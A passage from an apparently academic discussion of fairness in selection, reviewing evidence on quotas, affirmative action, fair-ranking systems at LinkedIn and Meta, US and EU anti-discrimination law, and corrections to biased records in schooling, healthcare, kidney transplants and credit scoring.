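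Parents had higher aspirations for their sons than for their daughters, and adolescents' own aspirations differed in the same way. After two cycles with a woman leader, this gap was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents, and the gap in schooling had disappeared. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, reports that in villages without a reserved post, boys were 6% more likely than girls to attend school and 4% more likely to be able to read and write. Girls in those villages also did 79 more minutes of housework a day than boys. The difference was 18 minutes smaller where women had led for two cycles.

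The councils that got a woman leader were chosen at random, so villages with and without one should have been similar beforehand. This makes the case the best evidence among the five that a rule about who is selected can change how people acquire qualifications.

But the study doesn't support the mechanism in the economic models, in which people train because employers reward training. Beaman and colleagues found no change in young women's job opportunities, and concluded that girls and their parents were mainly responding to a role model. The council may also have spent its money differently under a woman. A nearer well, for example, would cut girls' housework whether or not anyone admired the leader. The adolescents were at most 15 when surveyed, so the study can't show whether higher aspirations led to different careers.

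### Women on company boards in Norway

Norway's law applied to public limited companies, but its main purpose was to help women in business more generally. In *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019) studied whether it did.

The quota worked better on the boards than its critics might have expected. The women appointed after the reform were more qualified on many observable measures than the women who served before it, and the gender gap in earnings within boards fell substantially. Companies had apparently been overlooking qualified women, much as the record in the worked example misses qualified members of group B. However, this comparison with earlier women directors doesn't show how the new directors compared with the men they replaced.

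Very little changed outside the boardroom. Bertrand and colleagues found no robust evidence that the reform benefited other women employed by the same companies, and no clear effect on women who had similar qualifications to the new directors but didn't get a seat. Women's enrolment in business degrees did not change, and the earnings of recent male and female graduates did not converge. Young women preparing for business careers knew about the quota and expected it to help them, but it did not affect their plans for marriage and children.

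These findings cover only the short run. Norway also imposed the quota on all public limited companies rather than a random selection, so it is harder than in India to know what would have happened without it. A small benefit to women in lower positions at these companies could have gone undetected.

### Why the Indian quota had wider effects

Neither study found that women in leading positions improved the job prospects of other women. In education, Indian girls caught up with boys, but Norwegian women's choice of degree stayed the same.

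One likely reason is that village council leaders are more visible than company directors. Everyone in an Indian village can know who leads the council, and many of the girls in the study had seen a woman in that position for much of their childhood. Few teenagers anywhere could name a company director. But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian women preparing for business careers knew about the quota.

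Responding is also much easier in India. Parents who revise their hopes for a daughter can immediately keep her in school and give her less housework. A Norwegian student who wants to become a director has to choose a degree and then build a career for perhaps 20 years. The requirement that boards include more women hardly changes the value of a business degree, because so few graduates will ever join a board.

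Leaders also differ in their power over other people's careers. *Can role model women in politics help married women reduce suicides?* describes research by Arvate and colleagues on Brazilian towns that elected women as mayors. More women became top and middle managers in the towns' public organisations, because the mayors appointed women who then appointed others. Private organisations showed no such effect. A company director usually has little say in hiring for ordinary jobs, which may be why other women in the Norwegian companies gained so little.

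Two countries are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Still, the evidence from both suggests that a quota is more likely to change how people acquire qualifications if the people it selects are well known locally and the next step is easy to take. Most algorithmic selection doesn't meet the first condition. For example, borrowers rarely know whom else a bank has approved.

### US contractors after the obligation ended

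President Johnson issued Executive Order 11246 in September 1965, a few months after his speech at Howard University. The order required companies with sizeable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the local, qualified workforce. Companies with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to write a plan for each workplace, identify jobs in which they employed too few minorities, and set goals and timetables. The government enforced the order lightly. It had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts by 2001, and it reviewed about 1% of the covered workplaces in 2004.

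Companies often gain and lose contracts, so the obligation starts and stops on different dates at different workplaces. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used this variation and the workforce reports that employers filed between 1978 and 2004. His main sample has 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped. He compared them with workplaces that never held a contract, adjusting for regional trends and size.

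| Period | Yearly change in the Black share of employees, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 |
| After the first contract | +0.18 |
| Before the last contract ended | +0.32 |
| After the last contract ended | +0.17 |

The Black share rose by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 13.5%, in the five years after a workplace first became subject to the order. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the obligation ended. This growth was slower than just before the obligation ended, but Miller still finds an effect more than ten years later.

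For an average workplace of about 170 people, 0.8 points is one or two employees. Miller notes that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points in the Black share of the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans over this period. But contractors may have hired some of their additional Black employees away from other employers, in which case the gain for Black workers overall would be smaller than the gain at contractors.

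Contracts are not assigned at random either, which could bias the comparison. Miller's main evidence against such bias is that the Black share was flat before the first contract, and that future contractors started out with almost the same shares as other workplaces. He also considers whether former contractors kept hiring Black workers because they hoped for new contracts. Among those that had gone four years without a contract, only about 8% won one the next year, yet the group's Black share was still growing. It grew just as fast at workplaces that never regained a contract as at those that later did.

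Coate and Loury's mechanism is unlikely to explain this pattern. Workers look for jobs across a whole region, so an obligation on one company barely affects whether they train. The change must have happened mostly inside the companies.

Miller favors the explanation that employers got better at judging applicants. An employer that relies on its staff's contacts may know little about Black candidates. Having to hire more of them makes it more useful to identify the strong ones, so the employer invests in personnel specialists, job tests or links with schools, and keeps these after the obligation ends. In the worked example, an employer that must fill 330 places from group B has a strong reason to find the 90 qualified people missing from the record, while an employer that can fill its places from the existing list has almost none.

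If Miller is right, a requirement about outputs led employers to repair their own records, contrary to the objection that correcting outputs distracts from upstream reform. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Earlier research by Holzer and Neumark found that contractors used more screening methods than similar employers. Larger employers also screen more and tend to have a higher Black share of employees, and Miller finds that this share tends to rise as a given workplace grows. He can't rule out other explanations, such as managers revising their prejudices or Black employees recommending people they know.

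The order also let employers decide how to comply. Because they had goals rather than fixed quotas, they could take time to look for qualified people, which makes Coate and Loury's patronizing outcome less likely. Stricter rules may have less lasting effects. Conrad Miller cites Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal's study of police departments that courts had ordered to meet racial hiring quotas. When the orders ended, the departments kept their gains, but the Black share stopped growing.

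Other studies of the contractor rule found smaller effects. Fidan Kurtulus estimated an immediate effect of under 0.1 points, which disappeared within about four years. Conrad Miller replies that such comparisons treat former contractors as if the order had never affected them, and so understate its effect if that effect persists after a firm stops contracting. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a later working paper from the US Census Bureau, avoids this problem by using an event study based on Miller's. It found no effect on employment shares or hiring for any minority group in data from 2000 to 2014. Either the order had become ineffective by then, or employers had already made the easy improvements.

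Ending a preference can also undo its effects. In *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?*, Rosa studied US states that stopped favouring businesses owned by women and minorities when awarding contracts. These businesses gradually shrank, Black-owned ones most of all, but were no more likely than others to close. The preference here went to the businesses themselves, and a state that had favoured them for years may have learned nothing new about how to judge their bids.

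### Representative rankings at LinkedIn

Recruiters search LinkedIn for people to contact about a job. The system retrieves everyone who matches the search, and a model ranks them by the likelihood of a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn then reordered the results so that their gender mix matched that of everyone retrieved.

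If a share p of the matching candidates are women, the first k results should include at least p × k women, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The same rule applies to men, using their share. The program fills the list from the top. Whenever a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to its highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender has not reached its maximum. Suppose 40% of the matches are women, but the model scores five men highest. The first five places then go, in order, to two men, a woman, a man and a woman.

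In 2018, LinkedIn spent three weeks testing a way of ranking candidates that was designed to represent men and women proportionately. The test covered hundreds of thousands of recruiters, a randomly chosen half of whom got the new ranking. The proportion of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The less well represented gender typically had about 77% of its proportionate share of the top 100 places in the old rankings and about 99% in the new ones. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all recruiters on its site worldwide.

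In the test, equal representation did not worsen any of the customer outcomes LinkedIn measured, which is evidence against the assumption that it causes a large loss of quality. The test shows much less about women's careers, because the published message counts are totals for all candidates and don't reveal whether women received more messages, let alone more jobs. Three weeks was also far too short for women to acquire new skills in response.

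The choice of pool limits the effect further. LinkedIn compared the top results with the people who matched the search, but Geyik and colleagues say that statistical parity would require comparing them with all candidates. If a search retrieved the 660 people listed as qualified in the worked example, 210 of whom are in group B, a representative ranking would give B 32% of the top places. This would stop the model from widening the recorded gap, but the gap would remain.

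Geyik and colleagues reordered the model's output because a separate step at the end works with any model and, in their experience, is easier than removing bias from the training data. They regard the reordering as a "fail-safe" that complements work on the data.

### Who sees Meta's housing advertisements

Meta agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System as a result of a lawsuit. In June 2022, the Justice Department alleged in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc.* that the algorithms that choose which Facebook users see housing advertisements relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, as Reuters (2022) reported. It also stopped using a tool for finding audiences for housing advertisements.

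The system is meant to make the age, gender and estimated race of an advertisement's audience match those of the users eligible to see it. Meta said it would extend the approach to advertisements for jobs and credit, according to RTTNews. Marketing Dive reported that the consultancy Guidehouse would check Meta's compliance. The Justice Department and Meta later agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until June 27, 2026.

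*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real advertisements. The system reduced the differences between groups but raised what advertisers paid for each person reached. If that cost rises by a quarter, for example, the same budget reaches a fifth fewer people. Users then see fewer advertisements for homes, which is the levelling down that critics of parity warn about.

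The evaluation attributes the harm to the terms of the settlement as well as the software. The settlement permits levelling down, lets Meta apply the system only to small advertisers, and counts how often an advertisement appears rather than how many people see it. An advertisement that 1,000 men see once and 500 women see twice would count as equal, although it reached twice as many men. The harm was avoidable, because an alternative tested in the evaluation showed the advertisements to more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers.

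The settlement's measure covers only who is shown the ads, not whether anyone applied for a home or moved to a different neighbourhood. Meta could therefore meet every target without any effect on where people live.

Still, the systems at Meta and LinkedIn complicate the distinction between outputs and causes. A landlord can choose only among people who know a home is available, and a recruiter interviews people whose profiles came up in a search. Changing who sees an advertisement corrects the platform's output, but it also changes the landlord's pool of applicants before the landlord decides, much like the career fair in Bynum and colleagues' example. How much such a correction helps depends on what happens at the next stage, which neither company's published targets covered.

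### US law in late 2026

The contractor rule that Miller studied no longer exists. Executive Order 14173 revoked it in January 2025.

Private employers remain subject to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Since 1991, its text has covered disparate impact, meaning an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Agencies have used the four-fifths rule to spot such practices. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's plan to rescind part of its 1978 guidelines fits that policy. But a president cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue, and employers still have a reason to check their selection rates.

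Title VII also restricts how employers may close a gap. The 1991 amendments prohibit them from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using separate cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Lipton and colleagues proved that separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to reach a given pair of selection rates. Employers can still replace the test with a fairer one or recruit more widely, which is roughly what Miller thinks contractors did.

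In university admissions, the Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* leaves very little room for considering race directly, but more room for race-neutral rules such as percentage plans. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, point out that the ruling could affect affirmative action more generally because it makes broad statements about the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. They describe one view of that guarantee on which the government may not classify people by race at all, and another on which the law should reform practices that keep historically oppressed groups in a lower position. Group-specific cut-offs are very hard to defend on the first view, whatever caused the gap.

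New York City requires employers to publish differences in selection rates but not to eliminate them. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may use automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often, and the employer must publish the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 50% and continue to use the tool, at the risk of a lawsuit under Title VII. This is close to the diagnostic use of fairness measures that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recommend, except that the auditor doesn't have to find out why the rates differ.

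### Positive action in the European Union

European Union law prohibits treating people less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It also prohibits using apparently neutral criteria that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that they serve a legitimate aim in a proportionate way. Weerts and colleagues note that differences in education can count as a justification, even if past discrimination partly caused them. So the law may leave unjust life's bias in place.

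EU countries may go further and adopt "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages, but apart from the duty to accommodate disabled people, EU law does not require them to. The Court of Justice has accepted training and outreach much more readily than quotas. Its main rulings on selection concern women:

| Case | Policy | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the post if women are under-represented | Unlawful |
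| *Marschall* | The same preference, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* | A minimum percentage of women, at least equal to their share of graduates in the field, with individual assessment | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* | A sufficiently qualified woman gets a university post over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

The EU's 2022 directive on company boards keeps within these limits. It set large listed companies a target of having the under-represented sex hold 40% of non-executive director positions, or a third of all director positions, by June 30, 2026. But companies have to prefer a candidate from that sex only when the candidates are equally qualified, and they can make exceptions in individual cases.

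Statistical parity is hard to reconcile with this case law if groups differ in their qualifications. The decision maker would then have to select some less qualified people because of their group, as in *Abrahamsson*, and do so automatically, as in *Kalanke*. Weerts and colleagues conclude that fairness constraints would probably be unlawful if courts treated them as quotas. This is a considerable obstacle to the bias-transforming measures that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend.

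Algorithms also raise a practical question about when candidates count as equally qualified. If a model gives a woman 0.90 and a man 0.92, the difference may be well within the model's margin of error, but a court might still read it as proof that the man is better qualified.

Weerts and colleagues mainly argue that many corrections are not positive action. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral. If its data understate one group's qualifications, correcting them prevents discrimination against that group, and the strict rules on quotas should not apply. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute said this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

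## Field studies of changing how qualifications are recorded

When data understate one group's qualifications, an institution can sometimes correct the data without changing how it selects people. Several American institutions have tried this. In the cases below, the records changed while the selection rule stayed the same or nearly the same. Researchers tested the changes to the health and mortgage records on existing data.

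| Setting | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Gifted classes in a Florida school district | IQ tests for pupils whom parents or teachers referred | A short test for every pupil, then IQ tests for high scorers |
| College entrance in 11 states | Entrance exams for pupils who signed up | Entrance exams for every pupil in public high schools |
| University of California | Grades and test scores compared across schools | Rank within the applicant's own school |
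| Extra care for very sick patients | Predicted cost of treatment | Predicted illness |
| Kidney transplants | Estimate of kidney function that adjusts for race | Estimate that leaves race out |
| Mortgages | Credit files that are less informative for some groups | Equally informative files |

### Testing every pupil for gifted classes

Florida pupils need an IQ of at least 130 to qualify for gifted classes, or at least 116 if they are still learning English or their families are poor enough to get free or reduced-price school meals. Until 2005, one large district found candidates mainly through referrals from parents and teachers. Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of the district's pupils but only 28% of its gifted third-graders.

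The district responded to this disparity by giving all second-graders a non-verbal reasoning test in class, starting in spring 2005. The test took less than an hour, and high scorers went on to a full IQ test. The IQ thresholds did not change. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared the two year groups before the change with the two after it.

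| Third-graders | Gifted, 2004–05 | Gifted, 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Pupils with the lower threshold | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| All other pupils | 5.1% | 6.6% |

Part of this growth may reflect longer trends. After adjusting for them, Card and Giuliano attribute 2.7 percentage points of the growth among Hispanic pupils and 0.9 points among Black pupils to screening. The estimate for white pupils, 0.7 points, could easily be due to chance.

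The new pupils met the same standard as the old ones. Among pupils to whom the lower threshold applied, those found by screening and those whom adults would have referred anyway both had an average IQ of about 124. A fifth of those found by screening scored 130 or more, enough to qualify without the lower threshold. They had somewhat lower marks on state achievement tests than the referred pupils, and their parents were much less likely to speak English. Card and Giuliano suggest that parents and teachers often fail to recognise ability in poor, immigrant and minority children whose marks are unremarkable.

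Screening left the selection rate for Black pupils far below the white rate. It rose from 19% to 36% of the white rate, but the gap barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.9 percentage points. The Hispanic rate rose from 36% to 75% of the white rate. Matching the original white rate would have required 47 more gifted pupils per 1,000 Black third-graders, and the increase was only 16 per 1,000. Equal rates would probably have required a lower IQ threshold as well as a better search.

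Some of the remaining loss happened after the IQ test. In 2006–07, 6.4% of the pupils with the lower threshold had a qualifying score, but only 4.3% had gifted status by the end of third grade. Among other pupils, the figures were 7.7% and 6.6%. The final decision still drew on parents' and teachers' views, which may be why disadvantaged pupils were more likely to drop out at that point.

The district cut its budget for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010, when money was short after the Great Recession. By 2011 the gifted share had returned to its level before screening began. This reversal is strong evidence that screening caused the increase. It also shows that teachers had not learned to spot the pupils they had been missing. In Miller's study, by contrast, the Black share of federal contractors' employees kept growing after the contractors' obligation ended.

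### Making college entrance exams compulsory

Able pupils can also go unrecorded because they never sign up for an exam. Since 2001, eleven states have required all public high school pupils to take a college entrance exam, the ACT or the SAT, and have paid for it. Hyman (2017), in *ACT for All*, estimates that before the requirement, for every ten poor pupils who earned a college-ready score, another five would have done so had they taken an exam. He made this estimate by predicting the scores of pupils who took neither exam, as UConn Today's *Free Admissions Tests Help More Poor Students Go to College* explains.

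Making the exam compulsory raised the number of poor pupils with a college-ready score by half. The old record therefore covered about two thirds of the college-ready poor pupils, close to the 70% coverage assumed for group B in the worked example.

Enrolment at four-year colleges rose much less. Hyman found only small increases and calls the compulsory ACT "far from a cure-all". Chalkbeat's *When states pay for the SAT or ACT* notes that his estimate is probably conservative, because the policy probably helped pupils in his comparison schools too. A similar study of Maine's SAT requirement found an increase of two or three percentage points. A pupil with a new score still has to apply, win a place and find the money, and the exam doesn't directly help with any of these.

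The policy does not seem to have reduced accuracy. The pupils who went to college because of it stayed there at about the same rate as their peers, according to Campus Technology's *Requiring College Exams Boosts Enrollment* (2017). If the exam had drawn in pupils who were not ready, more of them would probably have left. The policy also cost states less than $50 a pupil. Chalkbeat reports that Michigan's version raised enrolment more per dollar than tuition aid, the preschool programme Head Start or large cuts in class sizes in the early grades. Even a small effect can justify a policy this cheap, but most of the gap in college enrolment remains.

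### Ranking pupils within their own school

An SAT score of 1,100 may mean different things depending on whether the pupil's school offers advanced courses. Percentage plans deal with this by comparing pupils only with their classmates. Texas, California and Florida adopted such plans after bans on affirmative action, and New York now has one too, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Why percent plans for university admissions are not a colorblind success*.

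From 2001 to 2011, a California policy gave the top 4% of each high school's graduates a large advantage in University of California admissions. In *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity*, Bleemer (2021) compared applicants who just made the top 4% with those who just missed it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the advantage. At schools with few opportunities, the policy led over 10% of applicants who just made the top 4% to enrol at a selective campus instead of a less selective public institution.

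Half of these students came from lower-income families. Their average SAT score was at the 14th percentile of their university classmates, as Bleemer reports in the 2024 version. Bleemer estimates that attending the selective campus made these students more likely to finish a degree within five years and raised their earnings early in their careers. Opponents of preferences often predict instead that such students will struggle and would do better somewhere less demanding.

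That is good evidence that SAT scores understated what these students could gain from a selective university. The scores may still have accurately measured what they knew at 18. A percentage plan partly corrects a record and partly changes what the university selects for, from preparation to the ability to benefit from a place. Whether the university used its places well also depends on what the displaced applicants lost. Bleemer's method applies to students near the 4% line, so it gives little guidance on how far a university could extend the plan before students stopped benefiting.

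A percentage plan is a kind of statistical parity between schools, because the top 4% of pupils at every school qualify, however well the school teaches them. Its effect on racial groups depends on who attends which school. Suppose groups A and B are equally numerous, and worse treatment leaves B's pupils with lower marks. If every school is evenly mixed, perhaps 6% of A and 2% of B will qualify, but if the groups attend entirely separate schools, 4% of each will. So the plan equalises rates between racial groups most effectively where schools are most segregated, and integrating a state's schools could widen the gap in eligibility.

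### Predicting illness instead of cost

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health needs. They use software to find these patients, and the industry applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to examine one common product.

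The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost is a convenient measure of need because insurers record it precisely and sick people usually cost more to treat. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients. The software treated these lower costs as a sign of lower need. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

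Common fairness checks would have missed the problem. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the scores were well calibrated for cost. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those whom the software enrolled automatically, so it selected about 4.4% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the software disadvantaged white patients. Enforcing statistical parity would have made the problem worse by taking places from Black patients, who were already getting too few for how ill they were.

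Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, without using race, and changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
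| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether its accuracy rose or fell depends on what the programme is for. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients loses no accuracy that matters for that goal.

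A separate simulation produced a much higher Black share. It replaced healthier white patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the line were equally ill, which raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, but a hospital choosing whom to enrol for the coming year would have to predict it, so the results in the table are a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

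Doctors did little to make up for the faulty scores. They made most of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing by lottery among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to try predicting an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758.

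The new label probably still understates how sick Black patients are, though less than the old one did. A chronic condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the sample saw doctors outside hospital less often than white patients did. Blood tests and blood pressure readings are less affected by this problem, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

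### Taking race out of the kidney equation

Doctors use a person's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well their kidneys filter blood. Until recently, the equations most US laboratories used also included race. Researchers in the 1990s had found higher creatinine levels in Black participants and attributed this to greater muscle mass. The equations therefore gave Black patients estimates about 16% to 18% higher than those for other patients with the same results, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

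This affected transplants because waiting time helps decide who gets a kidney. US patients can start accumulating it once their estimate falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. With a 16% adjustment, a Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 had an adjusted estimate of about 21. She could not start accumulating waiting time until her unadjusted estimate fell to about 17, while a white patient with the same blood test would already have been doing so.

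The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, adopted a requirement for race-neutral estimates in June 2022 and left the threshold of 20 unchanged. The new estimates did not correct the waiting times of people already on the list, which had started late. The OPTN board therefore voted unanimously to backdate them, in a policy that took effect on January 5, 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

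By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years each and a total of more than 51,000 years. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the effects in a sample of 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. According to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026), the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly.

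Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one person up the list usually moves someone else down. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund stresses in HCPLive that the correction did not take transplants away from other groups, but the evidence does not firmly establish this. If every additional transplant had been taken from other candidates, their transplant rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000 listings, because they are more than twice as numerous. A study could easily miss a change that small. Those candidates would have lost only an advantage that the faulty equation had given them.

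Transplant rates have since fallen by about 0.1 per 1,000 listings a month. The decline is the same for Black candidates and for others, so it is not evidence that the correction's effect is fading. Restoring lost years once should produce a single jump in transplant rates rather than continuing growth.

The race-neutral equation still gives only an estimate. If some of the difference in creatinine that the early studies found was real, leaving race out will make some Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. But the old adjustment applied to every Black patient regardless of muscle mass, and its errors delayed treatment for people who were seriously ill. Starting some patients' transplant waiting time slightly early does much less harm than starting others' years late.

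The rules in force in 2025 require each transplant programme to check every candidate's eligibility for restored waiting time, but a candidate qualifies only with old records showing a kidney function estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or lower without the race adjustment (OPTN, 2025). *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible Black patients at one centre, only 109 regained waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Patients who saw a doctor regularly before their kidneys failed are the most likely to have these records, so the remedy may have missed those with the worst access to care.

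### Thin credit files

The faults in records discussed so far made one group's figures too high or too low. Credit files can also be less informative for one group, with errors in both directions. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used data on 50 million US consumers to measure how well a widely used credit score separated mortgage applicants who later defaulted on some debt from those who did not. For rejected applicants, who had no mortgage to default on, they used car loans, credit cards and other borrowing. On a standard measure of predictive power, the score did 7% worse for minority applicants than for others and 9% worse for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes.

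Random errors might seem to cancel out, but they don't when an applicant has to clear a high bar. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants. With a single score, the estimate is

estimate = w × applicant's score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is larger the more reliable the score is. Suppose the group average is 50, the lender requires 60 and an applicant scores 70. If w is 0.8, her estimate is 66 and she gets the loan. If w is 0.4, her estimate is 58 and she doesn't. Noise has made it harder for a good borrower to prove that she is one.

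Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model could close the gap in how well credit scores predict default for minority and other borrowers. They tried training a separate model for each group and giving minority applicants more weight in training. Neither made a meaningful difference, whether they used simple statistical models or machine learning with 219 variables. Differences in people's credit files, including the number of accounts, past defaults and the lack of a mortgage, accounted for roughly half of the gap. Scores predicted much less well for people with one or two accounts than for people with ten or more, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two.

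A fairness constraint cannot supply the missing information either. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 60 in each group would repay, but A's files are more informative.

| | Strong files | Of these, would repay | Weak files | Of these, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 45 | 50 | 15 |
| Group B | 50 | 35 | 50 | 25 |

A lender that needs an 80% chance of repayment will approve people with strong files in A and nobody in B. Statistical parity could make it approve people with strong files in B as well. Then 35 reliable borrowers in B would get loans, but 15 people in B would default, compared with five in A, and 25 reliable borrowers in B would still have no loan. Equal opportunity requires approving reliable borrowers at the same rate in both groups, which would mean approving about 70 people in B, of whom 25 would default. If B's files were as good as A's,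 the lender could approve 45 reliable borrowers in B with only five defaults. Blum and Stangl's theorem that equal opportunity recovers the best rule does not cover this case, because they assume that files are equally informative in both groups.

To estimate the effect of better credit files, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borrowers at the edge of approval were. They studied the extra borrowers US banks approve just before regulators examine their lending to poorer neighbourhoods. Among these borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of non-minority borrowers defaulted, so there was little sign that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard. Yet banks approved only about 35% of minority applicants, compared with more than half of non-minority applicants.

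In a simulation of lending, making credit scores equally precise across groups raised the approval rate for minority applicants by eight percentage points and closed about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of that gain came from approving people whom a fully informed lender would not have rejected. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 percentage points. These figures depend on a model of how lenders behave, and the estimates for low-income applicants rest on weaker data, so they deserve less confidence than the results from Florida, where a district actually changed its procedure.

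### What made the corrections possible

In each successful correction, a better measure already existed and one organisation had the authority to adopt it. The Florida district had IQ tests and psychologists to give them. States could buy an exam that colleges already trusted. The software manufacturer had diagnoses in the same insurance data as costs. Correcting the kidney equation took only a new formula, and the OPTN could require every transplant programme in the country to use it.

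Credit records are harder to improve, because many lenders contribute to a credit file and a bank cannot fill in a thin one with loans the borrower never had. It is also not obvious what data to add. Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, which traditional files leave out, but this did not narrow the gap in predictive power between poorer and minority borrowers and everyone else. Half of that gap remained among people with similar files, perhaps because the disadvantaged borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to foresee.

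Records based on referrals, optional exams and medical costs depend on a parent asking for a test, a pupil registering or a patient getting to the clinic. People with less money, time or English take these steps less often, and their absence from the record can then be mistaken for a lack of ability or need. Universal screening and compulsory exams make the institution responsible for the first step, as does the rule that transplant programmes must check every candidate's eligibility for extra waiting time.

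Most of these changes avoid the legal obstacles to statistical parity, because testing everyone or using a new label gives no group preference. The exception is the waiting time correction, which only Black candidates can receive because the old equation had disadvantaged only them.

Statistical parity also helped diagnose the problem in Florida, where the district acted because it had noticed how few of its gifted pupils were Black or Hispanic. The same test would have misled the hospital, where Black patients already had the higher selection rate. A gap in selection rates is therefore a useful reason to check how qualifications are recorded, but the records may need checking even without one.

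### When the qualification itself is unequal

Correcting people's records does not change their qualifications. In the worked example, correcting group B's records closed only part of the gap, because schooling had left fewer of its members qualified. Low-income mortgage applicants are in a similar position, since even a perfectly accurate file would show the effects of low wages and unstable jobs. They default more often on average, and more precise scores would identify some risky borrowers whom banks now approve by mistake, which offsets much of the gain for reliable borrowers.

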